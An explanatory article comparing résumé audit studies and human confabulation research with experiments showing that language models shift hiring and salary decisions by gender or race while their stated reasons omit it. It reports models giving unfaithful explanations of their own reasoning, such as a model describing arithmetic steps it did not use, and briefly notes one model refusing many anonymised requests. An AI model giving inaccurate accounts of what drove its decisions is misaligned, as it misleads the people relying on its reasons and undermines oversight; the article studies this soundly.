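# Human audit studies and confabulation research as analogues for biased AI justifications

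## What is being compared, and the terms needed

Employers, lenders and admissions officers who turn people down can usually give a reason that sounds acceptable, but social scientists have long doubted that it is always the real one. In a matched-application experiment, also known as an audit or correspondence study, they send out applications that are identical except for a cue such as the applicant's name, and compare the responses. Many employers reply more often to one group than to another. Psychologists who study introspection set up situations in which they know what influenced a person's choice, then ask the person to explain it. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also sort job applicants or approve loans, and they write out reasons as they do so. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found that some models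 shift their decisions with gender, race or religion while none of these appears in their stated reasons. The resemblance to people is obvious, but judging how deep it goes is harder and requires carefully defined terms.

### One hire, several explanations

Suppose a manager has two finalists for a job, a man and a woman. The man has a master's degree and three years in the trade. The woman left school at eighteen and has twelve years in the trade. The manager hires the man and explains that the job calls for proper schooling. Later a similar job comes up, and this time the man has the twelve years and the woman has the degree. The manager hires the man again and explains that nothing replaces experience. The manager keeps hiring the man in later rounds, and the stated reason (the reason the manager gives for the choice) is always whichever strength the man has. Criteria shifting is the plainest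 of several names psychologists have for changing how much a qualification counts depending on which candidate has it.

The manager may be lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. A manager who knows that gender decided the matter, but tells the rejected woman that schooling did, is lying by this definition. A manager who says only "He has a master's degree", which is true, and leaves her to draw the wrong conclusion has misled her without lying. Keeping quiet about the real reason is not a lie either. Some philosophers define lying more broadly and would count both as lies.

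Confabulation is giving a false account of one's own reasons without intending to deceive. The term comes from clinical work on memory loss. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes a man with brain damage who said he had been married for four months, when he had been married for thirty years. Asked how he could then have four children, he said they were adopted, and he believed it. Healthy people do something similar when they explain choices whose causes they cannot observe. In Bortolotti's hiring example, a company director says he picked Tim over Arya because Tim was more confident and had more experience. Arya matched Tim on both, and the choice was caused by a bias the director was unaware of. For Bortolotti, the fault in such an explanation is that it is ill-grounded, meaning that it is not based on evidence about what caused the choice. An ill-grounded explanation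 may still be true, since a person with no access to the cause can guess right.

The invented manager differs from Bortolotti's director in that the man does have the degree. This makes the manager harder to catch, because anyone who checked the stated reason against the files would find nothing wrong with it.

Rationalization is building an acceptable case for a conclusion favoured on other grounds. In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) describe a person who favours a conclusion because of some factor that is poor evidence for it. The same factor then biases the person's search for justifications, and none of those justifications mentions it. They exclude deliberate lies, because a rationalizer must at least weakly accept the reasons given. They also propose two counterfactual tests. The first is whether the person would still favour the conclusion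 without the justification. A manager who cites a man's degree as the reason for hiring him would still want him if he lacked it, and would cite experience instead. The second is whether the justification would still have seemed good enough without the preference. A manager with no preference for men would not have thought that a master's degree outweighed nine extra years in the trade. Schwitzgebel and Ellis treat these tests as signs of rationalization and not as a definition, since even a badly biased reasoner sometimes finds an argument that would have convinced anybody.

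Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, uses "rationalization" more narrowly, for beliefs and desires that people concoct after acting and that would have made the action rational. By this definition, the manager rationalizes only if the choice comes before the talk of schooling. The broader definition also covers a manager who opens the files with a favourite already in mind.

*Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality* (Jefferson, 2018) distinguishes confabulation from rationalization by purpose, though the two overlap. People confabulate mainly to explain themselves, filling a gap in what they know, and rationalize mainly to justify themselves. A manager who said "I took him because I get on better with men, but with that degree it was the right choice anyway" would be justifying without confabulating. Few people talk like that, because it makes it look like an accident that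 the choice was right. More often, they offer the justification as if it were the explanation, and if they believe it, they are both confabulating and rationalizing.

A single hire does not reveal these differences. A liar, a confabulator and a rationalizer would all pick the man and say "schooling". So would an honest manager who puts schooling first and would have hired the woman if she had held the degree. Bortolotti adds two more readings of such cases. The decision-maker may hold a false belief about the candidates and correctly report that this belief decided the matter, or may hear "why did you choose him?" as a request for good reasons rather than causes. If the man is still chosen across a run of decisions in which the candidates' strengths are swapped, that is strong evidence against an honest manager who always puts schooling first. It does not distinguish the liar from the confabulator,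 because they differ in what they knew and intended, which a hiring record does not include.

### The two measurements

A record of decisions and reasons can establish an unstated factor, which is something that shifts decisions but is not cited in the stated reasons. Papers on language models call this an unverbalized bias. Establishing one requires both a counterfactual test of what moved the decision and a record of the reasons given. The test uses a counterfactual pair, two versions of one case that differ only in the factor under study. For example, a manager might be given the same file under a man's name and under a woman's. Without the test, the researcher has nothing to compare the stated reasons with. The record is needed because a manager whose decision shifted with the name may have said openly, "I wanted a man", in which case the factor was stated.

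Arcuschin and colleagues turn this into a formal definition for models that answer yes or no. Only the pairs in which the decision flips carry information about the factor. D⁺ is the set of cases that the model accepts when the factor is present or prominent and rejects when it is not, and D⁻ is the set of cases that flip the other way. The factor has a causal influence if the sizes of D⁺ and D⁻ differ by more than chance would explain, which the researchers check with McNemar's test. It is unstated if the model's reasons cite it in no more than a fixed share of the flipped pairs, which they set at 30 per cent.

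Suppose a model reads 1,000 applications, each once under a man's name and once under a woman's. It treats 920 alike, accepts only the man's version of 60, and accepts only the woman's version of 20. The acceptance rates therefore differ by (60 − 20)/1,000, or 4 percentage points. The corresponding figure in an audit of employers is the callback gap, the difference between two groups in the share of applications that get a positive reply. If gender made no difference, the 80 pairs with different decisions should divide about evenly, and chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 60 to 20 less than once in ten thousand tries. The researcher then reads the model's stated reasons for those 80 pairs. If gender appears as a reason in only 8, the mention rate is 10 per cent, and gender counts as an unstated factor.

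The result depends heavily on what counts as citing a factor. Under the rules of Arcuschin and colleagues, a model has cited gender if it writes that the applicant's gender is "not a factor", but not if it merely repeats that she is a woman. The 30 per cent threshold allows for mistakes by the second language model, which reads the explanations, but it also lets a factor get the label even if the first model cited it in a quarter of the flipped pairs. The finding applies only to a body of decisions, because a single pair may flip by chance when people or models answer the same question differently.

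Field audits provide the counterfactual test but seldom an explanation, because an employer who calls one of two applicants with matched résumés rarely tells the other why. Introspection research provides both. In its best-known experiment, which Bortolotti recounts, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked people to choose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but they explained the choice by softness or colour and never by position. Because the experimenters had arranged the stockings, they had evidence about the cause that did not depend on anyone's testimony. Newell and Shanks argued in 2014 that position had not determined the choices, although Bortolotti thinks the answers would still be evidence of confabulation if they were right.

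Models are easier to test than people. A researcher can show the same model both versions of a file thousands of times, with no risk that memory of one version affects the response to the other, and collect written reasons every time.

### What a model writes before it answers

A language model runs the text so far through many layers of arithmetic to compute a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes in this way before its answer. For example, given a résumé and a job description, it writes a few paragraphs weighing the applicant and then "yes" or "no". The chain of thought is an output, like the answer, and not a record of the computation. The answer may well depend on it, though, because every word in it becomes input for the words that follow.

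Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give an example from research on the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. To add 36 and 59, the model used several computations, including something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying. Barez and colleagues suspect that the design of these models partly explains the mismatch. Many components work at the same time, but the models produce text one word at a time, so a single narrative is likely to leave out some of the computations behind the answer.

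A faithful explanation is a stated reason that matches what drove the decision. Barez and colleagues require that the stated steps matter to the conclusion, that the conclusion depend on them, and that no critical cause be missing. They also look for sound reasoning, but less strictly, and they do not require an account of every internal operation. The manager's remark about schooling is unfaithful because the hire did not depend on schooling and the remark leaves out gender.

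An unfaithful explanation can still be fluent and persuasive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility in this way, and notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. One proxy is prediction, since a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in related cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations help with this on average, but that about 7 per cent of those from frontier models, and about 15 per cent of those from two small models, led every predictor to the wrong forecast. In one example, GPT-5.2 explained a choice between the deaths of four men and the deaths of four women. After reading the explanation, every predictor was wrong about what the model would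 do with the genders swapped.

The chain of thought may deserve more trust than this suggests, since some researchers hold that on hard problems the written steps are the computation and the model cannot reach the answer without them. Barez and colleagues take this view seriously, so they want faithfulness judged task by task. Résumé screening is probably not that kind of problem, because a model can answer "yes" or "no" without writing anything first. That leaves more room for it to give reasons that were only added to a decision already made.

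Reasons that a model gives afterwards, when someone asks, are even weaker evidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how six frontier models judged the age of authors, then collected the models' explanations after revealing the truth to them. The model that wrote most fluently about its own stereotyping also relied most on stereotypes in its judgements.

Whether a model can lie or confabulate in the full sense is doubtful, since a lie requires a belief and an intention. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) counts a case as self-initiated deception only if researchers show that the effect of misleading the recipient helped cause the model's preference for the answer, and find separate grounds for attributing a deceptive aim to the model. Systematic errors that clash with a later answer are not enough. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without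 Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, claims only a "structural analog" of confabulation. "Confabulation" also has an unrelated meaning in AI research. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) applies it to incorrect answers that a model keeps giving whatever its settings, often because the facts were missing from its training data. The terms "unstated factor" and "faithful explanation" avoid these difficulties because they describe decisions and texts, so they can apply to both a manager and a model.

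### Bias as a shift and bias as unfairness

In this research, "bias" means a systematic shift in decisions caused by a factor, without the accusation the word usually carries. Arcuschin and colleagues use the word in this descriptive sense and leave open whether a given shift is unfair, because that depends on the task. For example, their method detected a preference for Spanish speakers in one model. That preference may make sense when hiring a nurse for a clinic in Miami but not when hiring a warehouse clerk in Oslo, yet the counterfactual test would return the same kind of number for both. A shift in favour of women is also as much a bias in this sense as a shift against them.

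A measured bias of zero does not prove fairness, because biases in opposite directions can cancel out. A manager who favours men for the workshop and women for the front desk, by equal margins and in equal numbers of cases, will show no overall bias.

### Three claims inside one analogy

The statement that biased models behave like biased people can involve up to three claims, some of which may have better evidence than others. The most modest claim is that models show the same outward pattern as people, in which a factor shifts their decisions but the reasons they give don't mention it. To settle this claim, researchers only need to measure, in both people and models, whether the factor shifts decisions and whether the stated reasons mention it.

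A stronger claim is that the pattern has the same cause in people and models. The cause is unsettled even for people. Bortolotti allows that they may have no access to what moved them, or may have a motive for not accepting it, like a director who attends a workshop on implicit bias and cannot reconcile its lessons with her view of herself as an egalitarian. Jefferson likewise describes rationalization as a way of avoiding unwelcome conclusions about oneself. Chacón Sartori's account of models involves no self-image. In that account, a system built to produce probable text gives the sort of reason that usually accompanies such a decision. Barez and colleagues stress the mismatch between parallel computation and sequential text, which looks more like the human lack of access. Distinguishing these accounts would require evidence about the process itself, from experiments on a model's internals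 or from conditions that strengthen and weaken the pattern in both people and models.

The remaining claim is that models got the pattern from people. This is plausible, because models learn from human writing and employers who prefer men rarely put that in writing. But a model could inherit the pattern without sharing its cause, just as a clerk who copies out an old rejection letter reproduces its wording without having its author's motives. Researchers could investigate the claim by comparing a base model, trained only to continue text, with the same model after post-training, the later training that makes it an assistant. A pattern that appears only after post-training would be hard to attribute to human text alone, but people could still have passed it on at that stage, since post-training often relies on human judgements.

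## Résumé experiments on employers

Researchers know much more about how an applicant's name affects employers' decisions than about the reasons employers would give for them. Since at least 1969, researchers have sent employers hundreds of thousands of invented applications to measure how much a cue such as a name changes the replies.

### How the experiment works

Some researchers send actors to apply in person. They pair a White actor with a Black or Hispanic one, match the two for age, height and dress, and train them for several days to interview alike. Critics doubt that training can make two people interchangeable. The actors also know what the study is for, which may affect how they behave with employers. Written applications largely avoid both problems.

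*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, reports the best-known written audit study, run in Boston and Chicago. They started with résumés that real job seekers had posted online more than six months earlier and removed the names and contact details. They used Boston résumés in Chicago and Chicago résumés in Boston, replacing the schools and employers with local ones. They then sorted the résumés into a stronger and a weaker group and added a few items to the stronger ones, such as volunteer work, a certificate or a foreign language. Education was about the same in both groups.

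To choose names for the résumés, Bertrand and Mullainathan searched Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 for first names that were far more common among White babies than Black babies, or the reverse. For each name, they also asked 30 people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of someone with that name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black in the birth records, because many people did not recognise them as such.

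They then answered job advertisements in the Sunday newspapers, usually with two stronger and two weaker résumés for each. They randomly gave a Black name to one résumé of each kind and a White name to the other. Each employer saw a given résumé under only one name, but across the experiment the same résumé went out sometimes as Emily Walsh's and sometimes as Lakisha Washington's. Any difference in the average response beyond chance must therefore come from the names. They collected replies through voicemail boxes and email accounts, and counted a request for an interview as a callback.

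### The gap and the return to better credentials

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 job ads. Résumés with White names got callbacks 9.65 per cent of the time and those with Black names 6.45 per cent, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. An extra year of experience raised the callback rate by about 0.4 points, so having a White name rather than a Black one made as much difference as roughly eight more years of experience.

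The gap was nearly the same in both cities and did not differ detectably between occupations. About 29 per cent of the advertisements described the firm as an "Equal Opportunity Employer", but the gap at these firms was no smaller. Bertrand and Mullainathan doubt the innocent explanation that such firms attract many Black applicants and aim for a certain racial mix among interviewees. One reason is that the gap was just as large in managerial jobs, where Black applicants are scarce.

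They also compared how a better résumé affected callbacks for each group. They ranked the résumés once by their own judgement and once by the callbacks predicted by a statistical model, which they had fitted to a separate third of the sample.

| Ranking of résumés | Names | Callbacks, weaker résumés | Callbacks, stronger résumés | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' judgement | White | 8.5% | 10.8% | 2.3 points |
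| Researchers' judgement | Black | 6.2% | 6.7% | 0.5 points |
| Predicted callbacks | White | 7.2% | 13.6% | 6.4 points |
| Predicted callbacks | Black | 5.4% | 8.6% | 3.2 points |

Under the researchers' own ranking, better credentials seem to have hardly helped Black applicants. Under the predicted ranking, Black applicants did gain from a stronger résumé, though less than White applicants. White applicants gained 1.8 points more than Black applicants under the researchers' ranking (standard error about 1.6) and 3.2 points more under the predicted ranking (standard error about 2), but chance could produce either difference.

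If the difference is real, it seems related to criteria shifting, because the same certificate or extra year of work counts for less under a Black name. But Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest a simpler explanation, that employers with hundreds of résumés to get through may stop reading when they see a Black name and never weigh the credentials. Callback counts don't show whether an employer discounted a certificate or never read about it.

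Better information about the applicant did not eliminate discrimination in Europe either. Veit, Arnu and colleagues (2021), in *The "Big Two" in Hiring Discrimination*, analysed the responses of 13,162 employers in five countries to applications that sometimes contained signs of competence or warmth. Signs of competence slightly raised the rate of invitations and signs of warmth had no effect, but neither reduced ethnic discrimination.

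### Large American employers

A sample of newspaper advertisements gives an average over many employers, but doesn't show whether most of them are slightly biased or a few are very biased. To find out, Kline, Rose and Walters designed a much larger experiment, reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They chose 108 large companies and aimed to send each one 1,000 applications, eight for each of 125 entry-level jobs, with every job in a different county. The eight applications were planned as four pairs, each with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name. Some vacancies closed early and the pandemic interrupted the work, but they still sent 83,643 applications.

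Employers contacted about 25 per cent of the applicants with White names and 23 per cent of those with Black names. After adjusting for other features of the applications, Kline and colleagues estimated that a Black name reduced the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. This gap varied between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points excluding sampling error. The 20 per cent of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a rule that limits the expected share of false positives to 5 per cent, so about one of the 23 may be a mistake.

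The other 85 companies may also be biased. The results are consistent with every company favouring White names at least slightly, and a small bias is hard to detect even with hundreds of applications. The pooled estimate has a standard error of 0.17 percentage points, but the standard error for a single company is roughly ten times larger because most companies supplied only about a hundredth of the data. A company with the average penalty of 2.1 points would therefore be hard to distinguish from one with no penalty.

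Men and women did almost equally well on average because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies.

Kline and colleagues also looked at the outside firms whose software runs the companies' hiring websites. The gaps varied little between software providers, so the researchers doubt that screening algorithms explain the differences between companies. Companies that contacted applicants from a few central phone numbers had much smaller racial gaps, which may mean that hiring procedures matter.

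### Other countries and other decades

The gap in callback rates was 3.2 points in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment and 2.1 points in the later one, but the ratios differ much more. White applicants got 50 per cent more callbacks than Black applicants in the earlier experiment and only 9 per cent more in the later one, where employers replied to a far larger share of applicants. Quillian, Heath and colleagues (2019), in *Do Some Countries Discriminate More than Others?*, prefer the ratio for this reason. They think callback rates of 9 and 4 per cent show much more discrimination than rates of 45 and 40 per cent, although the gap is 5 points in both cases. Their discrimination ratio divides the majority's callback rate by the minority's. A ratio of 1.5 means that a minority applicant must send three applications for every two from a majority applicant to expect as many callbacks.

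A meta-analysis combined 97 experiments from nine countries in Europe and North America, with more than 200,000 applications. Native-born non-white applicants faced discrimination in all nine. White applicants got nearly twice as many callbacks as non-white applicants in the countries with the most discrimination, and about 25 per cent more in those with the least. France had the highest rate of discrimination, followed by Sweden, while the United States was in the lower group. White immigrants faced much less discrimination than non-white applicants.

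In *Meta-analysis of field experiments shows no change in racial discrimination in hiring* (2017), Quillian, Pager and colleagues found that White applicants in the United States had received on average 36 per cent more callbacks than Black applicants and 24 per cent more than Latinos since 1989. *Do black lives matter to employers?*, a later experiment with entry-level jobs in Boston and Philadelphia, found nearly the same gap between White and Black applicants in the period before the killing of George Floyd. Response rates were 24.5 per cent for White applicants and 17.9 per cent for Black applicants, a ratio of 1.37.

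In *Trends in Hiring Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities*, Quillian and Lee (2022) looked for change over time in 90 experiments from six countries. The overall trend is almost flat. Discrimination fell in France from a very high level to a high one, and rose in the Netherlands. Discrimination against applicants with Middle Eastern or North African names also rose in the 2000s. Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert found a decline in Europe between 2005 and 2020, but Quillian and Lee point out that this analysis did not adjust for changes in how researchers ran the experiments.

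Over the same decades, survey support for a "right" of White people to discriminate fell sharply. Northwestern University's *Racial discrimination in hiring remains a persistent problem* (2023) quotes Quillian as disappointed that changed attitudes and new laws have made so little difference to hiring. The contrast suggests that the views people are willing to express can change without a matching change in how employers act. This evidence is only indirect, because the surveys questioned the public rather than the employers tested in the experiments.

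### What a name tells an employer

A name may also suggest how rich or educated an applicant's family is. Kline and colleagues cite Gaddis (2017), among others, to show that parents' income and education differ between distinctive names within the same racial group. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites Crabtree and colleagues (2023) to show that names signal education, income and citizenship as well as race. An employer who turned down Lakisha might therefore have been reacting to her supposed social class.

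Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether employers were reacting to class, using birth records that showed what share of mothers of babies with each name had finished high school. The figure was 77 per cent for Aisha and 31 per cent for Latonya. Aisha got callbacks for 2.2 per cent of her résumés and Latonya for 9.1 per cent, the opposite of what we would expect if employers were reacting to class. Across the names in each group of the same race and sex, there was no sign that a more educated background helped. The test was weak because each woman's name appeared on only about 200 résumés and each man's on about 70. Kline and colleagues repeated the comparison with roughly a thousand applications per first name and again found no clear differences between names of the same race and sex.

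Neither test fully answers the objection. When the names in the Boston and Chicago experiment are ranked by mothers' education, every White name ranks above every Black name with available records. An employer who assumed that all Black applicants came from poor families would treat Aisha and Latonya alike, so comparing the two would not reveal this assumption. That employer's decisions would still shift with the name, so they would still be biased in the descriptive sense. The objection has more force against the further conclusion that employers dislike Black applicants as such. It also limits how far the result extends, since many Black applicants have names that do not signal race.

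### When one group is harder to predict

Even perfectly matched résumés can give a misleading result if the qualities a résumé does not show vary more in one group than in the other. James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised this problem in 1993, and Neumark explains it in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012).

Suppose an employer needs someone who will score at least 70 on a productivity scale, and every résumé in the experiment suggests a score of 60. In group A, hidden qualities add or subtract 5 points with equal probability. In group B, they add or subtract 15. Both groups average 60, and the employer likes them equally. But applicants from group A score 55 or 65 and never reach 70, while half of those from group B score 75. If the employer has only one interview to offer, it will go to someone from group B.

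If the researcher uses better résumés that suggest a score of 80, everyone in group A scores 75 or 85 and qualifies, but half of group B scores 65 and does not. The same employer now calls someone from group A, so the direction of the gap depends on how good the researcher made the résumés.

The difference in spread can also hide a penalty. Suppose the employer dislikes group B and takes 5 points off everyone in it. With the weaker résumés, the higher-scoring half of group B still just reaches 70, while nobody in group A does. Only those group B applicants get interviews, so in the experiment the employer appears to favour the group it penalises.

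Neumark's correction requires résumés of varying quality. In the example, moving from the weaker to the better résumé raised the chance of qualifying from 0 to 100 per cent in group A and left it at 50 per cent in group B. In general, credentials affect callbacks less in the group with the wider spread. If a credential adds the same amount to productivity in both groups, the researcher can use the difference in its effect on callbacks to estimate the difference in spread, then remove the effect of that difference from the gap.

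By this reasoning, the smaller return to credentials for Black names in Boston and Chicago would point to a wider spread among Black applicants. Fewer than one résumé in ten got a callback, so most applicants were below the bar, where a wider spread raises the chance of clearing it. The raw callback gap would then understate the penalty for a Black name. This assumes that employers valued a credential equally in both groups. If some employers stopped reading at a Black name, the response to credentials would be just as weak even with no difference in spread.

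The gap is real despite the variance problem, because the employer in the example does treat the groups differently. Kline and colleagues explain that American law forbids employers to let perceived race influence their decisions, whether out of dislike or because of a guess about productivity. The variance problem matters more in comparisons of gaps from different experiments, because résumé quality may account for part of the difference between them.

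### What the employers would have said

None of these experiments records the employers' reasons. Most employers in Boston and Chicago did not respond, and 83 per cent of the advertisements produced no callbacks. White applicants did better at 111 firms and Black applicants at 46. If no employer preferred Black names, those 46 results came from chance, and chance probably accounts for a similar number of the 111. Four résumés per firm are too few to show which of the 111 results came from chance. Experiments on language models are not limited to so few résumés.

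*Hiring Discrimination in the Organisational Context* notes that researchers can hardly collect detailed information from the employers they are testing without revealing the purpose of the test, which would spoil the experiment. It instead uses a survey in which recruiters in four European countries say how they would respond to hypothetical applicants and complete a long questionnaire about their organisations. This method produces much more information, but it measures hiring intentions rather than actual hiring.

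In a 2005 study, Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian compared what employers said about hiring former offenders with what they did. In an experiment in Milwaukee, Black and White men applied in person for entry-level jobs, some of them presenting a criminal record. A later telephone survey asked the same employers how likely they would be to hire an applicant with a drug conviction. Employers who heard about a Black applicant said they were about as willing to hire him as those who heard about a White one. In the experiment, however, White applicants with a record did much better than Black applicants with a record. The employers who said they were most willing to hire former offenders were no more likely than others to call one back.

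The racial contrast is the stronger of these results. *Do Employers "Walk the Talk" After All?* uses the study as an example of a design with too little data to support a finding of no relationship. If 100 employers said they would hire a former offender and 100 said they would not, and their true callback rates for such applicants were 12 and 6 per cent, a standard test would miss this twofold difference about two times in three.

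Even with more data, the survey would have measured what employers expected to do with an imaginary applicant, not the reasons they would have given for rejecting a real one. To collect reasons for particular choices, psychologists studied hiring decisions in the laboratory.

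## Résumé experiments on language models

Researchers who test employers have to compare averages, because an employer would notice the same résumé under two names. With a language model, they can submit the same résumé under every name and measure the difference in its responses.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models using the design that Kline and colleagues had used on large American companies. They invented four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their names, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. Each model had to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a telephone interview.

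Each model judged 24,024 pairs, so the standard error of its callback gap is between 0.1 and 0.25 percentage points. Kline and colleagues reached that precision only when they pooled all 108 of their companies.

### Early audits

In 2024 Johann Gaebler and three co-authors proposed matched-application experiments as a standard way to audit hiring models. They tried the method on applications for teaching jobs and found differences by race and gender that Keita and colleagues describe as moderate. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) lists the study among the audits that found favouritism toward women and minorities.

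Wilson and Caliskan found nearly the reverse in the same year. In Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, they describe putting 80 different names on each of some 550 résumés and matching the résumés to a similar number of job descriptions. They tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a program can calculate how close a résumé is to a job description. These models favoured female names in only 11.1 per cent of cases, according to Keita and colleagues, and they put Black men at a disadvantage. Embedding models don't generate text, so there are no stated reasons to check against their rankings.

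An and co-authors (2025) had language models score about 361,000 invented résumés. They report in VoxDev's *AI in hiring* that the models gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men with the same qualifications. By 2025, careful experiments had found models biased in both directions on gender and on race.

### Higher salary estimates for men

Keita and colleagues ran one of the largest of these experiments, published in November 2026. They took 2,484 anonymised résumés from a public collection and completed each in twelve versions, one male and one female for each of six groups (White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Native American and Arab). Work history, education and skills stayed the same. In one pair, Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her) is an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", while Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him) is "technical" and a "technical lead". A clause about memberships,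 and for some groups a language, signalled the applicant's background and was the same for men and women in each group.

Five models read every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert trained in fairness. They estimated a salary, suggested ten jobs and wrote a short recommendation. The average salary estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent ($756 to $2,715). Keita and colleagues analysed the data in 48 ways, and the gap favoured the male versions every time. The fairness-trained role did not reliably narrow the gap, and an instruction to judge by the name alone widened it in eight of the ten combinations.

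But a higher estimate for a "technical lead" than for a "people manager" may reflect the work these words describe rather than gender. To separate the two, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and made versions that paired a man's name, honorific and pronouns with the words written for women, and a woman's with the words written for men. They could then change one cue while keeping the other the same. With Llama acting as an ordinary recruiter, the name, honorific and pronouns added 1.33 per cent and the words 2.34 per cent, for a total gap of 3.67 per cent.

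| Model | Recruiter: male name line | Recruiter: male-coded words | Senior expert: male name line | Senior expert: male-coded words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41%* | +1.03% | −0.19%* | +1.49% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +0.45%* | +1.51% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +1.99% | +1.68% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +0.47%* | +2.85% |

Chance could explain the figures with an asterisk. The male-coded words raised the salary in all eight cases, but the male name line raised it in only four, where it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. Only the name line gives a clean counterfactual pair for gender. But if men and women describe themselves in different words, an employer using such a model would end up with a gender gap even if the model ignored every name.

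The written recommendations used warmer adjectives for female versions and more assertive ones for male versions, mostly by repeating words from the résumé. When only the name line changed, the share of warm or assertive adjectives hardly changed, even in models that changed their salary estimates. A reader could therefore have inferred little about the salary gap from the wording. But this is weak evidence of an unstated factor, because the models wrote the recommendations in separate requests and were not asked to justify a salary.

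Race had less consistent effects. Among ordinary recruiters, 19 of 30 comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference for GPT-3.5 and none did for Llama. These comparisons are also hard to interpret, because the models identified the White versions as White in only 8 per cent of answers when asked. Most of the five models are older, and OpenAI has retired GPT-3.5.

### Models that favour women

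Most other audits published in 2026 found an advantage for women. Of the 13 models that Gao and colleagues tested for gender, only GPT-3.5 reliably favoured men, by 1.92 percentage points. Ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no gap. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between CVs side by side, and nearly all favoured women across 70 professions. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations. The models favoured women and Black applicants and penalised disabled applicants, which the researchers attribute largely to post-training.

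Japan is a useful test of whether this is peculiar to Western résumés, since women hold only about 11 per cent of managerial posts there. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and wrote all instructions in Japanese. They made versions of each résumé with twelve male and twelve female first names, always with the surname Sato, and asked five models to score each version from 1 to 10. Résumés with female names scored 0.162 points higher on average, roughly equivalent to an extra point for one in six of them. The difference was largest for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and for Llama 3.3 it could have been chance. Résumés with female names also scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture.

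Telling the models to disregard name and gender left the gap at 0.137 points, a drop that chance could explain. In the four models that Hoffstedde and colleagues could test this way, replacing the name with a placeholder removed 0.135 points of a 0.139-point gap. (GPT-4o refused 42 per cent of the requests with a placeholder.) This reduction is unsurprising, because removing the name made the male and female versions identical word for word, leaving no gender cue for a model to respond to.

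Real résumés contain traces of gender besides names. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes an experiment in which six models wrote 35,280 résumés for men and women in 98 occupations. After the researchers deleted every direct reference to gender, a classifier could still identify the intended gender 81 per cent of the time. Removing names from such résumés would probably leave part of any bias in place.

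### Why the audits disagree

The audits conflict partly because they asked models for different outputs. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked seven older models three separate questions about the same 120 résumés: how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire the candidate, and how much to offer. The models were 14 per cent more likely to hire women and generally rated them higher, but all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered them less money. The overall pay gap was less than three cents on the dollar. The same models would therefore appear biased against men in an audit of hiring decisions and, in most cases, against women in an audit of pay.

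These results do not contradict each other, because Keita and colleagues asked about salaries, while Gao and colleagues and the Japanese study asked for decisions or scores. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a Harvard and MIT study of 86,000 AI responses, in which the same candidate got different salary advice depending on gender. It is less clear why a model would favour women in hiring and men in pay. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that models may overcompensate where a biased answer would be easy to spot, but their experiment did not test this.

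The wording of the job advertisement matters as well as that of the résumé. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), advertisements with "agentic" language, which stresses drive and independence, lowered the scores of female candidates. "Communal" language, which stresses cooperation, partly reversed the penalty. The six models in that audit received the candidate's gender and race as explicit labels, which are stronger and less ambiguous cues than names, and most of the effect came from the labels. The experiment that Bot Mutiny describes also produced different results when the researchers stated the gender than when they implied it with a name.

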